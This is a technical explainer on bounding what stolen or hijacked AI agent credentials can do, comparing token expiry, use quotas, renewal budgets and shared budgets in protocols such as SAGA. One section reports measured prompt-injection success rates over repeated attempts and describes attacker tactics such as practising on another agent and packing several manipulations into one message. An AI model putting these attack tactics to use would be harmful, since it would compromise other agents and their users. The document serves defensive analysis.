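Tying a token to its task might work better than setting a single fixed lifetime. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the usual OAuth procedure doesn't connect a token's authority to a task's purpose or duration. An individual draft submitted to the IETF would give A2A agents transaction tokens, which would last minutes and could grant no wider permissions than the token they derive from.

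Other agent protocols allow long-lived tokens. According to Louck and colleagues, ACP recommends short lifetimes but doesn't enforce them. CORAL, a framework in which agents can pay each other over a blockchain, uses tokens that last 24 hours by default. That is long enough for 86,400 requests at one per second, although CORAL has other protections against the reuse of old messages.

### Five-minute capability tokens

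Subramanian and Sengupta of Accenture Labs proposed in September 2026 that agents carry capability tokens, which are signed documents that name the agent, the person or agent that authorised it, the service it may use and the limits on that use. In their example, a user gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000 for a trip to Paris. The coordinating agent then gives a flight-booking agent its own token with a budget of $1,500. An agent that passes on authority this way can narrow the limits but not widen them.

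These tokens are hard to cancel because services can check them independently. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest, as one remedy, making every token expire after a short time ("say 5mins") and requiring the agent to get a new one. If the user has withdrawn permission, the renewal fails, so the withdrawal takes full effect within five minutes, plus any clock tolerance, even at services that are never notified of it. Subramanian and Sengupta offer the five-minute figure as an illustration and have not tested it, and they acknowledge that renewals add delay.

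Five minutes is still long enough for an attack as fast as the key vault theft Microsoft investigated. An attacker who has only a copied token loses access within five minutes, or never gets it if the service requires proof of the agent's identity, but one who has hijacked the flight-booking agent can keep renewing its token until the user or the coordinating agent withdraws permission. Until then, the $1,500 budget limits the attacker's spending more than the expiry date does.

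## Limiting a token by number of uses

A quota limits how many requests a thief can make with a stolen token, whereas with only an expiry date, a faster thief can make more. If Alice's agent issues a token with a quota of ten, whoever uses it gets at most ten answers, however quickly they send requests. But unlike an expiry date, the number of uses left changes with every request, so somebody has to store it outside the token.

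### Keeping the count

The service that receives a token has to count its uses. A counter in the holder's own software would restrain only an honest holder, because a thief with a copy of the token doesn't run that software. In SAGA, Alice's agent counts uses of the tokens it issues, and the Provider separately tracks how many more one-time keys Bob's agent may get.

For each request, the service checks that the token has at least one use left and then subtracts one. Suppose one use is left and two requests arrive together. For the first request, the service reads a count of 1. Before it writes 0, it reads the count again for the second request and still finds 1, so it answers both. Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on the order in which overlapping operations run.

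A thief can cause this on purpose and gain much more than one extra request. If 50 requests arrive at once and the service reads 10 remaining uses for all of them, it writes back 9 each time, so the 50 requests count as a single use. Doing this ten times turns a quota of ten into 500 requests. A thief who sends k requests at a time can multiply the quota by up to k.

To prevent this, the service has to check and reduce the count in one indivisible step. It can send its database a single command that subtracts one from the token's count if the count is above zero, and answer the request only if the database reports a change. The database runs such commands on the same record one at a time, so only one of two simultaneous requests can take the last use. SAGA's Provider needs the same protection. In Syros and colleagues' protocol, the Provider checks that Bob's agent has a one-time key left,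 sends the key and then reduces the count. Without a lock around those steps, two simultaneous requests could get two keys when Bob's agent was entitled to one.

A lock on one machine doesn't stop other machines running the same service from accepting requests. Suppose servers in London and Singapore each keep a copy of the count and exchange updates every second. If the token has one use left, each server can accept a request before it receives the other's update. If the connection between them fails, each may continue until its own copy reaches zero, so together they allow up to twice the quota.

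A single shared counter gives an exact limit, but every request has to wait for it, and the service must refuse requests whenever it can't reach the counter. The service can instead divide the quota beforehand, giving the London and Singapore servers five of the ten uses each. The total then can't exceed ten, even if the servers lose contact with each other. But if an honest agent sends all its requests to London, the server there will refuse the sixth even though Singapore still has five uses left.

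SAGA mostly avoids this problem because one receiving agent both issues the token and counts its uses. However, Syros and colleagues designed SAGA for agents on personal devices, which people often restart. If Alice's laptop restarts and her agent loses the count, the agent should refuse the old token, because resetting the count to ten would give a thief a second quota.

### Counting retries

Networks lose messages, so honest agents sometimes send the same request twice. If Bob's agent gets no reply, it can't tell whether its request was lost or Alice's agent answered and the reply was lost. Counting every request that arrives is the simplest rule, but it may deduct two uses from Bob's agent for one answer. Leaving requests labelled as retries out of the count would be worse, because a thief would label every request that way.

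A better method is to give each request an identifier that stays the same if the agent resends the request. Payment companies call this an idempotency key and use it to avoid charging a customer twice. The service stores the identifier, a fingerprint of the request and its reply. When a request arrives with a known identifier and the same contents, the service sends the stored reply without changing the count. If the contents differ, it rejects the request.

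Sending the stored reply is especially important when the receiving service is an AI agent. A language model can respond differently to the same message each time it runs, so running it again for every retry would give an attacker extra attempts to manipulate it without using up the token's quota.

The service should also reduce the count before it starts the work. If it did so only after the work succeeded, a thief could start many expensive jobs before the first one was counted, and requests that crashed the service would not be counted at all.

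### Single-use tokens and HashiCorp Vault

The smallest useful quota is a single use, which OAuth sets for authorisation codes. An application receives one of these short-lived strings when the user approves access, then exchanges it for its first access token. The issuer must refuse a second attempt to exchange the code. The standard also recommends revoking any tokens already issued for that code, since a second attempt suggests that somebody has stolen the code.

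SAGA could have worked this way too, with a new one-time key for each interaction between two agents. Syros and colleagues decided against this because the system would have had to generate and store a very large number of keys.

HashiCorp Vault, a widely deployed program that stores passwords and keys and gives them to other software, supports use-limited tokens. Whoever creates a token can set a maximum number of uses as well as a lifetime. Vault subtracts a use for each request, even if the request then fails, and revokes the token after the last use. A use-limited token can't create more tokens, so its holder can't get around the limit that way. Vault's lighter tokens, which carry all their own data and have no entry in its storage, can't have a use limit because Vault would have nowhere to keep the count.

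Vault can also issue a single-use token that retrieves a secret, a feature called response wrapping. An administrator sends the token to a new agent, which exchanges it for the secret. If a thief has already used the token, the agent's attempt fails, which warns the administrator to replace the secret.

Vault counts only the requests it receives. A thief could use a single request to read a database password, then log in to the database repeatedly until the password expired or somebody changed it. A quota therefore has to apply at the service where the thief would do the damage.

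### Quotas and rate limits

A rate limit restricts how many requests a token's user can make in a given period. A user who exceeds it has to wait, but the total number of requests can keep growing for as long as the token is valid. A daily allowance, which many companies call a "quota", is also a rate limit because it resets every day.

The stolen model key that Read and McCarthy followed was used for about 800,000 calls in a thirty-hour surge. A rate limit of one call per second would have cut that to 108,000, but the key would have kept working afterwards. A quota of 10,000 calls would have ended the surge within 24 minutes, but it would also have cut off the key's owner, whereas a rate limit only slows an honest user down.

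Parakhin also points out that a rate limit only slows an agent whose permission the issuer has revoked, and the agent may not detect the revocation. Under a quota, the agent soon has to request a new token, which the issuer can refuse.

### Parakhin's theorem

Parakhin, a data engineer at the identity company Okta, stated this argument as a theorem in March 2026. If a credential allows n requests, the agent can make at most n more after the issuer revokes it, however fast it sends them. This holds even if the receiving service never receives notice of the revocation.

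Suppose the agent has made k requests with its current credential when the issuer revokes its permission. The credential allows n requests, so n − k remain. Once the agent has used those, it has to ask the issuer for another credential, and the issuer refuses. The agent can therefore make at most n − k requests after the revocation, which can't be more than n. If n is 50 and the agent has already made 20 requests, it can make at most 30 more, however fast it works.

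The idea comes from computer processors, which keep local copies of shared memory and may work with outdated data until they refresh those copies. Parakhin treats a token as a similar copy because it records a permission as it stood when the issuer granted it. Some processors refresh their copies only at set points in a program, and an agent must likewise refresh its permission when it has used up its quota. Parakhin notes that the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, had independently proposed credentials that an agent may use only a limited number of times.

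The proof depends on the issuer not renewing a revoked agent's credentials. If one of the issuer's servers misses the revocation and keeps issuing new credentials, the agent gets another n requests with each one. Parakhin leaves to future work the case where two copies of the issuing service lose contact and disagree.

The theorem's limit also starts at the revocation, which may come long after the theft. A thief with a copied token and no way to renew it can make at most n requests in total. But a thief with stolen keys who uses up twenty tokens before anybody notices has made 20n requests, and can make up to n more after the revocation. The limit applies to each credential separately, so an attacker with five credentials could make up to 5n requests after all five are revoked.

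Finally, the thief must not be able to alter the count. In Parakhin's simulation, the number of uses left is stored with the agent, which requests a renewal when none are left. A thief's software could skip that step, so the theorem applies to a real service only if the service itself counts the uses.

### The simulations

Parakhin used simulations to compare a quota with three other ways of ending an agent's access. Time is measured in ticks, an arbitrary unit that could stand for ten milliseconds. In the fast-agent case, an agent that synchronises sales records makes 100 requests per tick, and the issuer revokes its credential at the start.

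| How access ends | Calculation | Unauthorised requests |
|---|---|---|
| The token expires after 60 ticks | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
| The agent checks with the issuer every 23 ticks | 100 × (1 + 23) | 2,400 |
| The issuer revokes the token immediately, and the message takes 5 ticks | 100 × 5 | 500 |
| The token has a quota of 50 | 50 | 50 |

The calculation for periodic checks assumes a network delay of one tick, but the scenario sets it at five, which would give 2,800. All ten runs of each method gave identical results because nothing in this scenario is random. The simulation therefore confirms that the software follows the formulas, but it isn't independent evidence for them.

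The expiry date allowed 120 times as many requests as the quota, which Parakhin presents as the central result. But this ratio follows from the chosen values. At 100 requests per tick, a lifetime of 60 ticks allows 6,000 requests, and the quota was set at 50. A lifetime of half a tick would also have allowed 50 requests, and a quota of 6,000 would have allowed 6,000. The comparison also favours the quota by leaving out renewals, since an honest agent working at this speed would have to renew its token 120 times as often under the quota.

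The quota's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on correctly guessing how fast the thief sends requests. If the thief made 1,000 requests per tick instead of 100, a token that expires after half a tick would allow 500 requests, while the quota would still allow only 50.

In the banking case, Parakhin's settings make the two limits almost equal. Each agent has a 50% chance of making a request in each tick, so it makes an average of 60 requests during the 120-tick lifetime. The quota is also 60. At tick 100, the issuer revokes the permissions of a chain of three agents. After that, expiry allows an average of 29.9 unauthorised requests, and the quota allows 32.3.

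Both numbers are roughly what simple arithmetic predicts. With expiry, the tokens have 20 ticks left when the revocation comes, enough for three agents to make about 30 requests. With the quota, each agent has typically made 50 of its 60 allowed requests by then, which leaves 30 among the three. The quota did slightly worse, but the difference could easily be chance, because its results had a standard deviation of 13.0 over only ten runs. The standard deviation for expiry was 2.6. Some of the quota's wider spread probably comes from agents that reached their sixtieth request just before the revocation and had already obtained a new token.

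In a third scenario, an automatic monitor notices that an agent has begun making 12 requests per tick and revokes its permission. A quota of 100 allowed 16.0 unauthorised requests on average, compared with 2,950.8 for expiry, a 184-fold difference. But the tokens had a lifetime of 3,000 ticks and the simulation lasted only 300, so none could expire, and the expiry figure is just the number of unauthorised requests the agent made before the simulation stopped.

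### Counting harm instead of requests

The main objection to quotas is that they count requests, which differ enormously in the harm they can do. A thief with 50 requests to a shop's refund system will use them to issue refunds, not to check order numbers. Parakhin accepts this, and describes an attacker who uses a quota of n requests on the n most damaging operations as an open problem.

A quota of Q requests limits the total loss only to Q × h, where h is the largest loss that one permitted request can cause. For example, a quota of 50 refunds of up to $500 each leaves $25,000 at risk. The remedy is to count dollars instead of requests. A total refund budget of $2,000 limits the loss to $2,000, however the thief divides it. Similarly, a database can count the records it returns, since one request may fetch a single customer's details or the whole customer table.

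When harm has no natural unit, the service can give each request a weight that reflects the most harm it could do. It adds up the weights and refuses any request that would take the total above the token's budget W. If no request does more harm than its weight, the total harm can't exceed W. An ordinary quota is the case where every request has a weight of one.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) develops this idea using methods from insurance. The AI agent never holds credentials for the payment system or database and can only propose actions. For each proposal, a separate program estimates how much more the action could cost than a safe alternative, such as drafting a large refund for a person to approve. The program adds a safety margin and sets aside the total from a fixed budget. It then issues a token for that one action, with an expiry date and a maximum loss. If the budget can't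 cover the total, the program takes the safe alternative or asks a person to decide.

The program deducts the amount set aside, even if the action causes no loss. It checks and updates the budget in one indivisible step, and it counts one refund split into five smaller ones as a single risk. If the possible loss rises above the token's maximum before the agent uses the token, the token no longer works for the original action.

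Chen's guarantee is probabilistic. If each of 100 actions has at most a 0.05% chance of costing more than the amount set aside for it, the total loss has at least a 95% chance of staying within the total set aside. But these probabilities are estimates, and a thief may look for actions whose cost the program underestimates. Chen says the system doesn't address stolen credentials and only partly mitigates prompt injection. It also doesn't count refunds below a fixed limit against its budget, so a thief who made many small refunds to different customers might never exhaust it. An ordinary quota would still be useful in that case.

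Choosing the budget is also difficult. Chen tested the approach on database changes, customer refunds, and recorded retail and airline tasks. The budget needed to let through half of the agents' consequential actions varied 22-fold across these settings, from 289 to 6,457 units.

A limit on spending is easier to enforce than a limit on information. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend up to $1,500 on a flight to Tokyo and finds one for $847, an amount a payment service can easily check. But Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no mechanism that limits the total information an agent uses according to what its task requires. A thief might combine several harmless-looking answers to work out something confidential, and counting requests or records would not reveal this.

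### Repeated attempts to manipulate an agent

A receiving agent can also ignore nine malicious messages and obey the tenth. Suppose an attacker has taken over Bob's agent and wants Alice's agent to reveal her private appointments. If each message has a probability p of succeeding, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all Q of them fail with probability (1 − p)^Q. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

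1 − (1 − p)^Q.

With p = 1%, the attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once under a quota of ten requests, 39.5% under a quota of 50, and 63.4% under a quota of 100. To keep the chance below 5%, Alice's agent could allow at most five requests. Surapani and colleagues write that a success rate of a few per cent may be tolerable when the result is bad text, but not when the agent can take irreversible actions, because the attacker can try again.

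The formula assumes that p stays the same across attempts and doesn't depend on earlier failures. Several tests measure how far this is from the truth. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document describing the model's safety tests, covers up to 15 prompt injection attempts against Anthropic's own and competitors' models. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's earlier results for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface, with up to 200 attempts. An older benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, went up to 100 attempts. In the tests for *BrowseSafe++* (2026), attackers started with a fixed injection and revised it in response to what the agent did, for a total of up to 64 attempts.

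The formula column below applies 1 − (1 − p)^Q to the success rate for one attempt.

| Source and model | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| The Decoder, Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| *BrowseSafe++*, Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 64 | 73.4% | 30.7% |
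| *BrowseSafe++*, GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 64 | 27.0% | 65.2% |

The formula usually predicts too many successes, largely because some situations are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme example, Anthropic tested Opus 5 operating a computer with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, and 0.54% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, the formula predicts that attackers making 200 attempts per scenario would break about two-thirds of the scenarios. They broke only one of 14, which accounted for all of the roughly 15 successes. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular agent, which may be almost immune or may be compromised within a few tries.

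The GPT-5.5 result is the opposite because the attackers learned from their failures. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition that may show the same effect on a larger scale. Across 272,000 attempts, success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. Against some models, successes became more frequent after several thousand attempts, possibly because participants were reusing methods that had worked.

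Attackers can benefit from repeated attempts even if they learn nothing from them. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) found that repeated attempts against one small open model were close to independent. About half of the attempts using the most effective type of injection succeeded. From these measurements, they calculated a 99.6% chance of success within ten attempts, or 93.6% if the attacker sends the same prompt each time.

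*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test closer to SAGA's setting. The agents in the test communicated through the Agent2Agent protocol. A prompt meant to extract sensitive information failed in all five trials when sent once, but worked in three of five when repeated up to 15 times. A success rate of about 6% per message would explain both results, although five trials are too few to confirm that rate.

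If the formula held, an attacker with a quota of ten attempts would have a 2% chance of success against Opus 5 and a 27% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol, based on the single-attempt rates that Anthropic measured. But a quota limits only the attempts that reach Alice's agent. An attacker can practise beforehand on another agent that uses the same model, or even on a different model. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, 284 of the 1,024 tasks were vulnerable on all seven agents. The attacker can also put several manipulations into one long message, so Alice's agent should limit the length of each message as well as the number of messages.

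## Combining the two limits and capping renewals

Suppose a token has a quota of Q requests and its holder has made k of them when a thief copies it. The quota leaves the thief at most Q − k requests. If the token expires after a further time r and the thief makes v requests per unit of time, the expiry date leaves at most v × r. The service refuses requests once the token reaches either limit, so the thief gets no more than the smaller number:

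min(Q − k, v × r).

If the holder keeps using the token, the holder's requests come out of the same Q − k requests, which leaves fewer for the thief.

For example, suppose a bearer token has a quota of 50 requests and lasts 15 minutes, and a thief copies it as soon as the issuer creates it.

| Thief's request rate | Limit from expiry | Limit from quota | Most the thief can get |
|---|---|---|---|
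| 1 per minute | 15 | 50 | 15 |
| 1 every 18 seconds | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 per second | 900 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 per second | 9,000 | 50 | 50 |

A thief reaches both limits at the same time when v = Q/L, which here is 50 requests in 900 seconds, or one every 18 seconds. A slower thief runs out of time before using all the requests, and a faster one runs out of requests first. This threshold changes as the token ages and its holder uses it. If the thief copies the token after ten minutes and the holder has already made 20 requests, five minutes and 30 requests remain, so the threshold is one request every ten seconds.

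The expiry date therefore restricts slow or late use, and the quota restricts fast use. The model key that Read and McCarthy followed was open to both kinds of use. For the first four days, the thief's side made at most 120 calls a day, or one every 12 minutes. At that rate, a quota of 50 calls on its own would have lasted ten hours, but a 15-minute lifetime would have allowed only one or two calls. The later surge reached about seven calls per second. At that speed, a 15-minute lifetime on its own would have allowed about 6,300 calls from a new token, while a quota of 50 would have run out in about seven seconds.

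### Thieves who can renew

This calculation assumes that the thief can't get another token, which is usually true if they have only a copied one. A thief with stolen keys or control of the agent can get more, each with a new expiry date and a full quota.

With a quota of 50 requests per token, a thief making ten requests per second uses up a token in five seconds. In an hour, ignoring renewal time, the thief could go through 720 tokens and make 36,000 requests, as many as with no limits. Each renewal gives the issuer a chance to refuse, but the issuer has no reason to refuse until somebody notices the theft.

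The system therefore also needs a renewal budget, which is the number of tokens an agent may get before a person has to approve more. Like a quota, it works even if nobody has noticed anything wrong.

### SAGA's allowance of one-time keys

In SAGA, the renewal budget is the number of one-time keys that the receiving agent's contact policy allows. Syros and colleagues give an example policy for a receiving agent called C, which Alice's calendar agent and others want to contact.

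| Who the rule covers | One-time keys |
|---|---|
| Alice's calendar agent | 15 |
| Any calendar agent at Alice's company | 10 |
| Any agent at Alice's company | 25 |
| Any of Bob's agents | 100 |

Alice's calendar agent matches the first three rules. The Provider applies only the most specific one, so the agent gets 15 keys rather than the largest allowance or the total of 50. A colleague's calendar agent gets 10, while an email agent at the same company gets 25 under the broader rule. An owner can therefore admit a whole company and still give a smaller allowance to one kind of agent.

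The Provider keeps a separate counter for each pair of agents. In Syros and colleagues' protocol, the Provider sets the counter to the allowance when one agent first asks to contact the other, then subtracts one for each key it hands out. Laws and colleagues say instead that the counter goes up with each key and that the Provider checks it along with the policy.

The two versions give the same result until the owner changes the rule. Suppose C's owner cuts the allowance of Alice's agent from 15 keys to five after the agent has used two. If the Provider counts down from 15, the agent still has 13 keys left unless the owner also resets the counter. If the Provider counts up and compares the count with the current rule, the agent has three left. An owner who lowers an allowance because they suspect an agent needs to know which version the Provider runs.

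### The ceiling for one receiving agent

Suppose an attacker takes over Bob's agent when it has made k requests to Alice's agent with its current token and has b one-time keys left. The current token allows Q − k more requests, and each key buys another token with Q requests. The attacker can therefore make at most

(Q − k) + bQ

requests to Alice's agent. If Alice's policy gives Bob's agent 15 keys, as in the example above, and her agent sets a quota of ten, the ceiling before Bob's agent gets its first token is 15 × 10 = 150. If the attacker takes over after the agent has used one key and made four requests, the ceiling is 6 + 14 × 10 = 146. The figure of 150 is only an illustration, because the 15 keys come from the sample policy and the quota of ten from a separate timing test.

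The ceiling is the same however fast the attacker works. Expiry can reduce the total for a slow attacker, who wastes part of each token. With a lifetime L, an attacker who makes v requests per unit of time and renews as soon as each token ends gets at most

min(Q − k, v × r) + b × min(Q, v × L).

With 15 unused keys, each with a quota of 50 requests and a lifetime of 15 minutes, an attacker can make 225 requests at one per minute, or 750 at high speed. The attacker can choose the speed, so Alice should plan for 750.

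SAGA's one-time keys also have no expiry date, so an attacker could spread the requests allowed under the ceiling over months unless Alice withdraws the allowance or Bob regains control of his agent. An end date for the whole allowance would prevent this, much as a maximum total lifetime does for OAuth refresh tokens.

### Adding up the contacts

Alice's policy protects only Alice's agent. To find the total number of requests an attacker could make with Bob's agent, somebody would have to add up the ceilings for every agent that accepts it:

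Σ [(Qⱼ − kⱼ) + bⱼQⱼ],

where j runs over those agents. If 20 owners each allow Bob's agent 15 keys and their agents all set a quota of ten, the total is 3,000 requests. The sum has to include agents that Bob's agent has never contacted, because their full allowances are still available. It also includes any tokens the agent already held, which the attacker can use at once.

Nobody in SAGA sets this total. Each owner limits the requests that reach one agent, and Bob, who may have to answer for what his agent does, can't limit the total number of requests it sends. The Provider could set such a limit fairly easily because it hands out every one-time key. It could count how many keys Bob's agent has taken across all its contacts, but the protocol has no such counter.

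MAGIQ has a total message limit for an agent that coordinates several others. In the basic version that Avizheh and colleagues describe, the agent divides its messages equally among its contacts, so with 60 messages and six contacts, each contact gets ten. For each contact, the agent creates the same kind of chain of secret values that MAGIQ uses to count messages between two agents. The owner then signs one fingerprint that covers all six chains, and each contact can check that its chain is part of the signed set.

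Every value in the chain depends on the recipient's identity, so a hijacked coordinating agent can't use the same ten messages with two different contacts. It also can't make a seventh chain without the owner's signature. In the basic version, the agent must choose its contacts before it starts, but Avizheh and colleagues also describe an extension that lets it choose them along the way.

### Rules that cover a group

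A rule that covers a group gives each member a separate allowance. Suppose Alice's rule allows every calendar agent at Bob's company ten keys, and her agent sets a quota of ten requests per key. An attacker who hijacks one of these agents can make up to 100 requests. If the company has 200 calendar agents and the attacker hijacks them all, the limit is 20,000 requests. An attacker could hijack them all if the company ran the agents on one server, or if they all read the same malicious calendar invitation.

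The same problem can arise with a single person. The last rule in the sample policy allows each of Bob's agents 100 keys, so each new agent that Bob registers gets another 100. SAGA's identity check makes it harder for one person to pose as many, but Syros and colleagues mention no limit on how many agents a verified person may register, so a dishonest user could keep registering agents to get more keys.

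Alice has a second cap that does cover the whole group. Her agent has a pool of one-time keys, and the Provider can't hand out more than the pool contains, whatever the policy allows. If Alice supplies 100 keys, the batch size in one of Syros and colleagues' performance tests, all other agents together can get at most 100 new tokens. With a quota of ten requests per token, they can make at most 1,000 requests, plus whatever remains on tokens they already have. But one agent with a large allowance could use up the pool, and then no other agent could get a new token until Alice added more keys.

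### Refills

An owner can add keys and change the contact policy at any time, and Laws and colleagues confirm that owners can also reset the counters. The ceiling therefore applies only until the next refill. If Alice grants Bob's agent f more allowances of B keys each, the ceiling rises to (Q − k) + (b + fB)Q. Two refills of 15 keys each would raise the original 150 requests to 450.

Only Alice can refill her agent's keys, so an attacker who controls Bob's agent can't do it directly. The attacker could try to persuade her, for example with a message that a project needs more meetings. A dishonest Provider could also hand out extra keys without asking her.

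The bigger danger is that Alice gets tired of approving refills and automates them. If a program gives Bob's agent 15 new keys every morning, the cap on total requests becomes a rate limit of 150 requests a day, and the attacker can continue until someone notices.

### Holding several tokens at once

Syros and colleagues describe an agent getting a new token after the old one has expired or reached its quota, but no check in their protocol makes the agent wait until then. The Provider checks that the policy allows the contact and that the agent has keys left. It can't check whether the agent's last token is still valid, because it takes no part in the requests between agents. Alice's agent checks the identity of Bob's agent and the one-time key before it issues a token. It stores the tokens it has issued, so it could also check whether an earlier one is still valid, but the protocol doesn't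 require this.

As written, the protocol would let a hijacked agent request all 15 keys one after another, exchange them for tokens and hold 15 valid tokens at once. The Provider releases keys one at a time to reduce what an attacker finds on a hijacked agent, but this does little to stop an attacker who asks 15 times.

Holding all the tokens at once doesn't raise the maximum number of requests, since each token still uses up a key, but it lets an attacker make more of them after Alice blocks Bob's agent. If the agent had one token at a time, the attacker could make at most ten more requests, because the Provider would refuse the next key. With 15 unused tokens, the attacker could make 150 requests before the tokens expired. A long token lifetime makes this worse. The capacity tests by Syros and colleagues covered lifetimes from one minute to 24 hours.

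Alice's agent could refuse to issue a token while an earlier one still works. This would be awkward if Bob's agent had two tasks under way, since each SAGA token is meant for a single task. A reasonable compromise would be to limit each agent to m valid tokens at a time. That would leave at most mQ requests after the Provider stops handing out keys, or 20 requests for two tokens with a quota of ten each.

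### Quotas shared by several agents

Separate limits can also fail when every agent obeys its own. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the job to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one item. Each stays within its limit, but together they can buy two. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) uses the same example to argue that limits on individual agents don't enforce a limit on the whole task.

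More careful checks by each agent on its own spending wouldn't prevent overspending, because no agent can see the total. *Global Coherence* (2026) gives a short proof for a shared budget of 10. Two agents start when nothing has been spent, and each decides to spend 6. Each decision is valid given what that agent can see, but the total is 12.

One remedy is a shared count for all purchases. Before an agent buys anything, the system reserves part of the count for that purchase, so that no other agent can use it. The system must check the count and make the reservation in one indivisible step, for the same reason that a service must when it counts the uses of one token. In Zhou and Zhang's example, the first purchasing agent to ask reserves the only item, and the system refuses the other. Wei and Xiong state as a theorem that indivisible reservations prevent agents working at the same time from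 exceeding a shared limit, but they have not measured such a system in operation.

The other remedy is to divide the budget into fixed shares. This avoids a common count, but an agent that uses up its share can't use what another has left.

Fixed shares limit how much a thief can spend, an advantage that *Global Coherence* doesn't discuss. Suppose four purchasing agents have $2,000 between them. An attacker who hijacks one agent can spend all $2,000 if there is only a common count, but only $500 if each agent has an equal share. A company could combine the methods by keeping the common total of $2,000 and also limiting each agent to, say, $800. An agent could then spend more than an equal share when it needed to, but a hijacked agent couldn't spend more than $800.

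Reservations also help when nobody knows in advance how much of a quota an action will use. The documentation for Golem, a platform for running agents, gives the example of a language model call that might use up to 4,000 units of text. The program reserves 4,000, makes the call, reports how much it used and returns the rest to the common pool. Relying on the program's own report is adequate if an attacker has only fed the agent malicious text, but an attacker who controls the program could report too little.

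Returning unused budget becomes dangerous when nobody knows whether an action succeeded. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show how a budget for two payments can lead to three. A coordinator gives agents A and B one payment each, and then:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The coordinator waits, assumes that A has failed and takes back A's payment.
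4. The coordinator gives that payment to B, which uses it.
5. A's original request goes through.

Zhu and Wang's solution is to keep a payment charged to the budget until reliable evidence shows what happened to it. Their system puts every unit of the budget into one of six categories, which must always add up to the amount originally issued:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

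After B's payment, one unit is committed. When A's reply goes missing, A's unit goes into quarantine because the payment may have happened. Nobody can spend the unit while it is there, which leaves nothing for B. If the payment service later confirms A's payment, the unit becomes committed, and if the service proves that no payment took place, it becomes available again. If the answer never comes, the system can mark the unit as forfeited. Honest agents may lose some of their budget this way, but the total stays within the limit.

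The agents can't move units between these categories themselves, because a hijacked agent could then report that its successful payments had failed and get the money back. Zhu and Wang tested the design with crashes, lost messages and delayed payments. When they deliberately reintroduced refunds after a timeout, their checks caught the fault. The guarantee depends on every payment passing through a trusted gateway.

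AI agents make uncertain outcomes harder to handle because they may not repeat a failed request exactly. As Zhou and Zhang point out, an agent may react to a timeout by changing the order, splitting it in two or trying a different tool. The request then carries a new identifier, so it looks like a new purchase to the service. The system can still refuse it if the uncertain purchase still counts against the task's limit of one item.

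## What tight limits cost and how to set them

When a token reaches its quota or expiry date, an honest agent has to stop and get another. In SAGA, the agent asks the Provider for a one-time key and then exchanges it with the receiving agent. A smaller quota or shorter lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, but it also makes honest agents stop more often.

### The delay per request

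Syros and colleagues estimate the total delay for m requests to one receiving agent as

(R + 7 ms) × ⌈m/Q⌉,

where R is the round-trip time between the requesting agent and the Provider, 7 ms is the time that cryptography takes for each token, and ⌈m/Q⌉ is the number of tokens needed (m/Q, rounded up). Suppose Bob's agent makes 100 requests and R is 150 ms, so each token costs 157 ms.

| Quota | Tokens needed | Total delay | Delay per request |
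|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 15.7 s | 157 ms |
| 10 | 10 | 1.57 s | 15.7 ms |
| 50 | 2 | 0.31 s | 3.1 ms |

Raising the quota from 1 to 10 saves about 14 seconds. Raising it from 10 to 50 saves just over one more second but lets a thief make five times as many requests.

The rounding matters for short tasks. With a quota of ten, a ten-request task needs one token, but an 11-request task needs two, which raises the delay per request from 15.7 ms to 28.5 ms. A large quota doesn't help an agent that has many brief conversations. If Bob's agent sends five requests to each of 20 other agents, it needs 20 tokens, which take 3.1 seconds to get even if each allows 1,000 requests.

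The formula leaves out the round trip the two agents need to exchange the one-time key for a token. If that trip also takes 150 ms, each token takes 307 ms to obtain, and the delay at a quota of ten almost doubles, to 30.7 ms per request. The formula also holds only if the agent always uses up its quota. If tokens last five minutes and Bob's agent makes one request every ten minutes, it needs a new token for every request, whatever the quota.

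Syros and colleagues put their 7 ms measurement into the formula, along with round-trip times that network monitors had recorded in the United States, Europe and Asia. With the Provider on the US west coast, the calculated delay was typically under 25 ms per request once a token covered four or five requests.

### Slow models and fast agents

Syros and colleagues also compared SAGA's overhead with the time agents took to finish three tasks, using a quota of ten. The agents were in Asia and Europe, and the Provider was on the US west coast. Preparing an expense report took about 28 seconds, scheduling a meeting about 51, and writing a blog post together about 365. SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each task, less than 0.6% of the time the shortest one took.

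The overhead is probably identical because each task needed only one token. A 158 ms round trip plus 7 ms of cryptography gives exactly 0.165 seconds. If each task did need only one token, the comparison doesn't show what happens when an agent has to renew its token during a task.

The percentage is also small because language models are slow. In the expense task, the model took almost 27 of the 28 seconds. Laws and colleagues later ran the same three kinds of task with newer models, and the model's time on the meeting task fell from 50 seconds to 8.3. They also put the Provider's control software and its database on opposite coasts of the United States, which slowed the Provider and raised SAGA's overhead to 0.323 seconds. Together, these changes raised the overhead on the meeting task from 0.3% to 3.6%.

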